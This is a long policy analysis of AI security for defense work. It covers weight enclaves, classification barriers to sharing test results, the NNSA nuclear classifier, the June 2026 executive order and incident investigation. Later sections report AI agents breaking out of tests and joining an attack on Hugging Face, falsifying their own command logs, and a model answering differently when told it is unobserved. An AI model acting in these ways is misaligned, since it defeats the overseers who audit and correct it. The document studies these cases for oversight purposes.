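Researchers now change a line of code and rerun an experiment within minutes. In a weight enclave they couldn't write code interactively, and each program would need testing and a signature before it could run. Training across several sites would suffer more, because enclaves can't connect to one another over a network and any large transfer between them would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some training might manage with one such exchange a day, but they accept that distributed training may be infeasible.

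Few published figures show how much isolation slows research. OpenAI's 20 percent figure covers the computing for its monitoring, not researchers' time, and the Pentagon official who worked much faster at home was describing restrictions on tools more than isolation. Before committing to a building, a lab could measure the slowdown by moving one research team onto an isolated network for a month and comparing its output with that of a similar team.

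The draft limits the slowdown to research by letting AI-generated experiments run outside the enclaves, in confined machines on the wider isolated network. Less sensitive models don't need the enclaves either. A lab could isolate only the models whose theft would matter most and continue its other research at close to its present speed.

### What the government requires and offers

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security requirements for AI contractors. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers weights, source code and training data, and threats including theft, tampering, poisoned data and insiders. The strictest rules must give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems. The Pentagon must also weigh the harm of slowing AI development.

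The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the section sets no deadline for the requirements, only for a status report to Congress, due June 16, 2026. The Pentagon's general cybersecurity certification for contractors, which the new rules must build on, began with a law for fiscal year 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, AI contractors would face the new rules around 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target. A neighboring provision, summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), set a faster schedule, calling for a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days and a report by August 31, 2026. Whether the department met these dates is unconfirmed.

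A more basic gap is that Section 1513 applies only to AI that the department acquires, while the model most worth stealing may be one that a lab uses for its own research and hasn't sold.

In Memorandum 11, the White House told agencies to form partnerships with willing companies by October 3. These partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help with vetting and better protection for data centers. Joint red-teaming may be the most valuable of these, since the NSA knows how states break into networks and a lab's own testers mostly have to guess. Help with vetting would ease the California problem if the government kept the sensitive findings and gave the lab only a recommendation. It is unclear whether Anthropic, which the Pentagon still labels a supply chain risk, could take part.

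The day before the memorandum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the companies themselves must be "careful and thoughtful" about models that someone could turn into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Senators Banks and Gillibrand's October bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, the defense secretary would have 180 days to write the reporting rules. Companies would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the problem is material. These reports would be in addition to the 90-day certifications.

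Gillibrand had put the same 72-hour and seven-day limits in a broader bill in June, according to her office. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks linked the reporting rules to the annual defense bill and to his concern about Chinese nationals in US labs. In the House, Jackson (2026) proposed voluntary security guidance for contractors in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the Banks–Gillibrand bill has advanced since, or whether the final defense act will include its rules.

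The 72-hour limit should be manageable, because defense contractors already have to report many cyber incidents that quickly. The seven-day limit is weaker than it looks, because the count starts only when the company decides a problem is material, which could take a month. A better rule would start the count when staff first escalate the problem and let the company correct its report later.

The bill would also give the Pentagon records of who can access the weights at every major supplier. A foreign intelligence service could use these records to choose whom to recruit. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. The Pentagon could instead ask for the number of people with access and their roles, and inspect the names at the company.

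### Protecting a model that millions can use

Defense security mostly keeps outsiders away from a system, but labs have to protect models that the public can use. In *distillation*, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Locked rooms and clearances don't prevent this, because the rival never needs access to the weights. In April, the White House accused China of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

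In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a legitimate heavy user could match. To find such a campaign, a lab has to look across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronized activity and questions that together resemble a training set. It can then close the accounts as a group and tighten identity checks.

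The Pentagon will need similar methods for GenAI.mil, where a few hundred stolen accounts could each behave like an ordinary user. Its logs already record who asked what, but a search for one suspicious employee would miss a pattern spread across many accounts. Output caps won't solve this problem on such a service. If a public model gives 100 million 2-kilobyte answers a day, 200 gigabytes leave daily, and a 1-terabyte model could in principle leave in that traffic within five days. A thief who could hide data in only 1 percent of the traffic would need 500 days, so a cap helps even there, provided someone also inspects the output.

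A bipartisan bill in Congress would have NIST write advice on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defense (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Another bill, from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly, would have the NSA write security guidance for advanced AI, with public versions of its reports to Congress, according to ExecutiveGov. The quality of NIST's advice will depend on what the labs agree to share from their records of real distillation campaigns.

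## Where classification stops knowledge from moving

Classification rules that keep test results from foreign spies also keep them from the lab engineers who could act on them. They also stop labs from learning how their models fail in military use. Both problems grew in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities.

### From a secret question to a bare score

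Suppose the NSA wants to know whether a new model can break into a certain kind of router. The agency's hackers use a flaw in those routers abroad that the manufacturer hasn't found. For a realistic test, the NSA would ask the model to find that flaw. The question is classified because it reveals what the NSA can do. Under US rules, a document that restates classified information takes on the same classification, so the answer key and the model's transcripts are classified too.

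The NSA runs the test on a classified network, and the model solves 14 of 20 tasks. Most of the lab's engineers have no clearance. The NSA may tell them that the model scored 70 percent, or only that it crossed a threshold.

An engineer who wants to remove the ability has to know what it is. She could train the model to refuse every question about router security, but it would then also refuse to help administrators who repair routers. Training on the test questions would be more precise, but it would put secret text into the lab's training data, and the government might then have to treat the new weights as secret. She also can't easily tell whether a partial fix worked. If the next version solves 11 of the 20 tasks, the drop of 15 percentage points is about equal to its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

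The lab can't publish the fault, so other labs don't learn that their models may share it. Outside researchers also can't check whether the test was any good.

### From a military failure to the developer

Suppose the report-writing agent now runs on a classified network and confuses two enemy units with similar names. An analyst notices, but the transcript is full of secret reports. The lab can't see that network, so someone in the program must write an unclassified account and get a reviewer to approve it. The lab may receive a sentence such as "the model sometimes confuses organizations", from which an engineer can't reproduce the error. The analyst can correct the report by hand in a minute, so they have little reason to start the paperwork.

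The program can sometimes share a fault with the lab through an invented example. It replaces the real units with fictional ones, confirms that the agent still confuses them, and sends that version to the lab. This works only if the fault doesn't depend on the secret details. If the drone tool fails only on images from a secret sensor, any picture that reproduces the failure reveals something about the sensor.

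The NSA is probably collecting valuable evidence of this kind already. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the agency uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. Officials said the agency was testing the defenses of US military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. These tests show how the model performs against real, defended networks, and Anthropic cannot lawfully run them itself. A detailed account of the failures would also reveal which networks the NSA is studying.

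### Four kinds of secrecy

Four separate sets of rules restrict access to information, and clearing an engineer under one may not help with the others. People often call any information they can't have "classified," whichever rules apply.

| Kind | Who is kept out | Who can release it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | Anyone without a clearance and a need to know | The agency that classified it |
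| Restricted Data (nuclear) | Anyone without the right clearance and a need to know | The Energy Department, in some cases with the Pentagon |
| Controlled unclassified information | People with no government purpose for it, and sometimes all foreigners | The agency that controls it |
| Company confidentiality | Government testers, rivals and the public | The company |

Ordinary classification is based on an executive order and covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a lab's own discovery is not classified merely because it is dangerous.

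Nuclear weapons information is different because Congress restricted it by statute, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act covers data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, which it calls Restricted Data, no matter who produced them. Lawyers therefore call the data "born secret". In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, and the courts never settled how far the rule applies to private work. That question matters for AI labs because a model that worked out a weapon design from public physics might create Restricted Data on a company's ordinary server.

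Controlled unclassified information includes some export-controlled technical data and some details of network weaknesses. Nobody needs a clearance to read it, but a contractor has to keep it on computers that meet federal security rules. If a file is barred to foreign nationals, a lab's Canadian engineer can't see it, even though an American colleague without a clearance can.

Company confidentiality restricts the flow of information in the other direction, out of the labs. It kept examples from Anthropic's risk report out of METR's public review, and it protects users' conversations. Giving every engineer at a lab a Top Secret clearance would not remove these restrictions.

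### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic faced both nuclear secrecy and its own confidentiality when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The agency began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for purposes such as developing weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

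After a year of these tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier to flag worrying nuclear conversations. The NNSA couldn't share its secrets, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The agency instead wrote a list of risk indicators at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to receive it. The indicators were meant to distinguish talk of weapons development from nuclear energy, medicine or policy discussions.

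Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 test cases, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle, without either side having to show the other its secrets.

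The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures reveal roughly what the test contained. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful,

0.052 × *h* = 0.038

and *h* is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that means about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and about 80 harmless ones. Eighty harmless prompts with no false alarm show only that the false alarm rate is below about 4 percent, even if the prompts resembled real traffic. On 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations a day, a rate of 4 percent would produce 400 false alarms. Anthropic's statement that the result suggested the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussion therefore went further than the test could support.

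In real use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, flagging conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because nobody had written the prompts to match the indicators, but Anthropic gives no detection rate for it.

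The arrangement gave Anthropic a useful filter for finding worrying conversations, but Anthropic could not tell from the list whether Claude's answers would have helped someone build a weapon. The classifier may also miss any dangerous subject that was too secret to put on the list. The test may have missed it too, because the test prompts came from examples the agency could share. The NNSA could check for this by running secret prompts through a copy of the classifier on its own network and telling Anthropic only how many the classifier missed.

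Information moved more freely when Anthropic worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic gave both organizations' red teams direct access to its classifiers' scores, so testers could adjust an attack as they went. At critical times, the teams were in touch every day.

### The June 2 order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), applied classification to a much broader kind of test. The order gave three departments, acting partly through the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level after consulting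 other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The order pairs this with a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. The order rules out any mandatory license or preclearance.

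Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that the designation itself isn't voluntary and that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test without asking anyone. But the agency needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so a company can avoid that test by not taking part. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that companies that do take part may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. A lab can't easily plan a release date or design safeguards around a threshold it hasn't seen.

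### What the companies were told

The framework met its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Those that attended agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Fortune (2026) adds Microsoft and various smaller companies to the list.

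Researchers, allied governments and companies that weren't invited didn't learn what was in the White House's AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

Even the companies at the meeting had to rely partly on memory, because officials didn't let them scan or photograph the document. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the White House had earlier shared a draft and received the industry's edits. Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see details. Both accounts can be true only if the draft left out much of the final version or went to other people.

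By September, companies still didn't know who would review their models, how to approach the government or exactly what counted as covered. One participant told Axios that the definition amounted to officials saying "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for public reports of real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he named no participants. By then, the White House had told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA can still download and test those models itself.

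The NSA's role may have grown larger than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It doesn't identify the models. If the report is right, a voluntary program sometimes works like a licensing system, though the order disclaims one. A company might also have agreed to wait because the NSA showed it a real danger. Without a public record, outsiders can't tell whether a delay was justified.

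Classification can't explain all of this secrecy. The order requires a classified benchmark but doesn't classify the framework. Rules on how to submit a model, who may handle it and how long a review takes would be of little use to an attacker. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration nevertheless declined to produce key documents about the framework after the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

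### Less published testing

CAISI had been the government's main channel for unclassified results. In May it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

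Senator Ted Budd asked the White House on June 26 to let the center publish as much as possible. The *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites the center's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses decide what to avoid. Budd also supported the NSA's role and wanted the agency and the center to work together.

Some publication continues. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for chemical risks that it made with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Chemistry may be easier to study openly than hacking, where one good test question can reveal a flaw that attackers can still exploit.

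### What secrecy protects

A good test of dangerous knowledge would also help an attacker, even without the answers. Experts choose questions about the steps where most attackers fail, so an attacker who read them would learn where to spend time and money.

Published questions also find their way into training data. Suppose a model can really solve 40 percent of a benchmark's tasks, and it has memorized the answers to 30 percent of them, a random selection. It will score

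0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

or 58 percent. On a danger test, that error raises a false alarm. A developer who has the questions can produce the opposite error by training the model to refuse those and little else, so the score falls while the danger remains. A public threshold would likewise let a developer adjust a model until it scored just below.

The labs' own discoveries provide the best recent argument for secrecy. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The NSA issued a public warning on December 2, 2026, and the companies followed with a joint statement on December 5. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat and don't affect the newer standards designed to resist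 quantum computers. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, the companies will move their own systems to new cryptography by mid-2027 but won't publish their methods.

VandeHei reports that the discussions had gone on in private for months, since the summer, and that Google was also involved, to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of the labs did.

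The findings began as company secrets, and the labs worked with the government to keep them quiet. Publishing the mathematics in the summer would have given attackers a head start on everyone who hadn't yet replaced the affected systems. But organizations that bought or renewed those systems during the delay didn't know they would have to replace them sooner, and outside cryptographers still can't check the work or look for related flaws.

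This argument applies to attack details and test questions, but not to the rules of a testing program. Manual 5000.101 shows that the two can be separated, because it keeps the independent test set from developers but publicly explains how testers build one. The Pentagon's August decision to stop releasing DOT&E's test reports withheld far more than test items.

### Ways around the barrier

Each of the available workarounds lets through part of what a lab needs.

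| Workaround | What gets through | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared lab staff | Full results, for a few people | They can't explain the results to most of the colleagues who would fix the model |
| Sanitized test set | Questions that engineers can study and reuse | The most sensitive details, so a good score may not hold for the real threat |
| Score without reasons | Whether the model crossed a threshold | The cause, and any way to dispute the result |
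| Shared classifier | A working filter, which other labs can copy | Knowledge of what it misses; the model also keeps the ability |
| Classified annex | Full evidence, for cleared officials | Public readers can't judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

A lab can start by getting security clearances for a few employees, and OpenAI already keeps cleared staff involved in its classified work. But if a cleared engineer returns from a briefing and orders extra work on routers, she reveals what the briefing was about. She could hide the subject by also ordering work on nine decoy subjects, but that would require more training and probably cause more needless refusals. She may also need a separate Energy Department clearance for nuclear questions.

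A sanitized test must be validated against the secret one, just as simulated footage must be validated against real flights. The NSA could run both tests on several models and tell the labs how closely the scores agree. If a model solves 70 percent of the secret tasks but 40 percent of the sanitized ones, the lab should know that the sanitized test makes the model look safer than it is.

The NSA could give labs more detailed scores at little risk by numbering the tasks at random and reporting which ones a model solved, without describing them. A lab could then compare two versions of its model task by task, which takes fewer tasks to detect a difference than comparing totals. The agency would have to limit how often a lab submits a model, or the lab might end up tuning it to the test.

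Classifiers are the easiest of these to share. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other labs could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The classifier itself should go only to other labs, because an attacker with a copy could test prompts against it in private until one escaped detection.

A classified annex to a safety case lets officials see the secret evidence, but someone independent has to read it too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, act as assessors. These centers have secure buildings, suitable staff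 and no financial stake in whether a model is covered. The agencies would still make the final decision.

The proposal is practical, but these centers get much of their money from the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so they may hesitate to tell the department that its test is flawed. The government could also give security clearances to a few people from an evaluator such as METR and let them say publicly whether the secret evidence supports the conclusion. METR made a similar statement about redacted company evidence in its October assessment of Anthropic. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but the reviewers would not work for the agency that designed the test.

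Intelligence agencies write some reports with a "tearline", below which is a less sensitive version that they can give to people without the full clearance. This practice would help with most of these problems, and the NNSA's list of indicators served much the same purpose. Test designers could write a tearline for each task before the test begins, while they still remember which details are sensitive. A military program could do the same for failures by requiring a short unclassified description, and an invented example where possible, whenever someone logs a serious fault. A busy analyst would then not have to decide whether to write one.

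Results should also become public when the reason for hiding them ends. Under the rules for ordinary classification, an official picks a date or event for declassification, and the usual date is ten years away if nothing earlier suits. If a lab releases a model every three months, a result published after ten years would describe a model 40 versions old. For the router test, the official could instead choose an event, such as the manufacturer patching the flaw. Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date, so nuclear results will have to be released another way, and the labs will probably have to depend on lists like the NNSA's for as long as they test for nuclear risks.

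## Investigating and reporting failures

When a system fails in use, engineers can learn things that no test showed them, but only if the people involved are honest about what they did. A mechanic who may lose her job for admitting she skipped a check has a reason to keep quiet. US military aviation addresses this by investigating serious crashes twice.

### One crash, two boards

Suppose a drone carrying the vehicle-detection tool flies into a hillside while its pilot is watching the tool's marks. The Air Force first convenes a safety investigation board, whose only purpose is to prevent another crash. The board can promise witnesses confidentiality, so the pilot can admit that he had barely slept, and the contractor's programmer can admit that nobody tested the latest update. Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* explains that such a board can also weigh causes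 without meeting a heavy burden of proof.

The board writes its report in two parts. The first contains only facts. The second contains the confidential testimony and the board's deliberations, which the Air Force may use only to prevent accidents. Airmen who break key provisions of the rules on safety investigations (U.S. Air Force, 2023) commit an offense under military law.

The service's lawyers manage the other investigation, in which an accident investigation board gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and a public report. The board receives the whole factual part but none of the confidential testimony. It has to question the pilot again without promising confidentiality, and he may refuse to incriminate himself. U.S. Air Force (2020) instructions base these investigations on two sections of Title 10. One requires most of the board's voting members to come from outside the unit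 that had the accident, and the other bars courts from using the investigators' opinions about the cause as evidence.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civilian crashes, can subpoena witnesses, and their statements are not privileged, according to a U.S. Air Force guide for investigators. The NTSB publishes its findings, but nobody can use its report as evidence in court.

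### Whether the protection works

Nobody has run an experiment comparing investigation boards that can promise confidentiality with boards that can't. Serious Air Force accidents have become far rarer since the 1950s, but engines, training and navigation also improved, so the decline can't be credited to confidentiality alone.

The best evidence that people report more mistakes when they are protected from punishment comes from civilian air traffic control. In 2001 a Danish law promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment to controllers who reported their own mistakes. Denmark's air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), an aviation industry guide. Most of the rise must be mistakes that controllers would earlier have kept to themselves, since they can't have started making 65 times as many.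 The law also made reporting compulsory, which accounts for some of the increase. The evidence may apply less to fatal accidents, because a pilot explaining a crash risks more than a controller reporting a near miss.

Critics object that the protection keeps information from people with a stake in the investigation. When an injured pilot sued companies over his ejection equipment, the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements from those companies. Alan Diehl, a former Air Force safety official, argued in *Silent Knights* (2002) that commanders used the system to conceal their own failures. The safety board's recommendations are also privileged, so outsiders can't easily check whether the Air Force followed them.

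The protected category has shrunk. Until the mid-1990s, the Air Force treated cockpit recordings as privileged, which sometimes left the people running the public investigation guessing about the cause. It now gives them the recordings. Protecting a recording gains nothing, because the recorder captures what happened whether or not anyone trusts the investigators.

Public reports can still arrive late. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) describes an investigation in which the Army blamed "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management". The Army completed the investigation in May 2026, but the report became public only in October, when victims' families distributed a copy. By then Congress had been arguing for months about a bill on the equipment the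 report recommends.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an Army air defense system whose software classifies objects on radar and can fire at them automatically or only with the crew's permission. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members, giving investigators an early case of automation killing friendly forces.

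Britain published a summary of its inquiry in May 2004. The software had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radar, using criteria too broad for the threats in Iraq. The jet's identification signal probably wasn't working, and the battery had poor communications with its headquarters. The operators had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

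Ten days later another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot. *Army of None* (2018), by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes the sequence. Crews were keeping their launchers on standby to avoid another mistake, but they left the system in automatic mode, the most dangerous setting. When a false missile track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired automatically.

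In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, published a summary of its own Patriot review, which called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. The board also noted that with about 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 allied flights, Patriots had observed friendly aircraft perhaps millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill someone. Two wrong shootdowns in two million observations would be a rate of one in a million, too low for any practical number of test trials to detect.

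The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012, required displays that trained operators can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Crew training proved harder to change. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that training still didn't prepare crews well enough to supervise the automation. The investigators had identified the problem correctly, but nobody was required to show that the Army had solved it.

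### What Anthropic's investigation contains

Frontier labs have no second board. They describe failures in system cards and blog posts and choose what to include. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that public information usually lacks the detail needed to explain why an AI agent caused harm. Investigators need to distinguish faults in the system, such as bad training data, from faults in its surroundings, such as a planted instruction, and from errors in the agent's reasoning. To do this, they need activity logs and access to the system, which the developer normally controls.

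Anthropic's September assessment of its test break-ins is the most detailed investigation it has published. Anthropic corrected its July explanation, released the full record of the worst run, and tested whether its monitors would have caught the three break-ins it disclosed in July. It also explained an embarrassing training decision more frankly than military accident reports usually explain design choices. Anthropic had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and released the one without them because employees found it more usable. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior.

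The search for other cases is harder to judge. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test records but left out others that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling records for METR, and found the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found all four known cases and no others as severe.

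Four successes are weak evidence of how many cases the search could miss. If *m* is the share of cases it misses, the chance that it finds all four is (1 − *m*)^4, which falls to 5 percent only when *m* reaches about 53 percent. A search that misses half of all cases could therefore have produced the same result. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting a few hundred invented break-ins among the records and counting how many the search finds.

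The assessment is incomplete in other ways. Anthropic hadn't yet studied the fourth break-in in depth, and it postponed the separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported. The assessment also focused on the models rather than on how two companies came to leave a connection open. An accident board would have asked who approved the configuration and who was supposed to be watching runs that lasted up to 34 hours. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate for at least eight weeks, with permission for employees to share confidential information. METR could answer these questions if it investigates the people involved as well as the models.

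In an odd parallel to protected testimony, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. But its answers were inconsistent, so investigators should treat them as a reason to run another experiment rather than as proof of harm.

### Six days inside OpenAI

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI gave outside investigators access much sooner. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, about six weeks after the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

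The investigators had around 1,300 very long records to read, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Unlike crash investigators, they also had to deal with subjects that had looked for ways to falsify their own records. In roughly 7 percent of the records examined, the agents under investigation had made at least one command look like a different one. All the falsification they saw was minor, but a lab still needs to keep its logs where no model can write to them, just as an aircraft's recorder is kept out of the pilot's reach.

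OpenAI chose the dates in scope, which excluded earlier incidents and a later compromise of its own systems. It could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR reported that, apart from omissions it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. More troublingly, it admitted that concern about discouraging labs from inviting investigators affected its judgment during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have this concern.

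In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI to list all such incidents and to say whether it had restricted the audit. The letter cited a Time report in which an OpenAI employee said related incidents had "been happening for a while". According to The Decoder, METR now wants labs to log every case of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation.

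### Deadlines and fines

California, New York and the European Union have made some reports compulsory. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | First report due | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
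| EU, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU's code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates and a final report.

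For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. New York's short deadline has the same weakness as the one in the Banks–Gillibrand bill, because the developer decides when it starts running.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's four break-ins probably didn't qualify. The falsified records at OpenAI come closer to qualifying, though the company could dispute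 that they showed a materially greater risk. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which is arguably what these exercises became.

Much of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins therefore depends on voluntary disclosure. Incidents also need to be investigated after they are reported. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* (2026) points out that the AI Act's separate article on high-risk systems specifies what to report, to whom and by when, but not how to investigate.

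### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children.

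The Pentagon has published no explanation of the Iran school strike. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. That month, lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released the findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

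The fullest account of the causes comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, though its headline overstates it. The officials blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the military's targeting system, had recommended the school as a target. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) reports that US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so its account needs confirmation, but President Trump did publicly blame Iran before the investigation finished.

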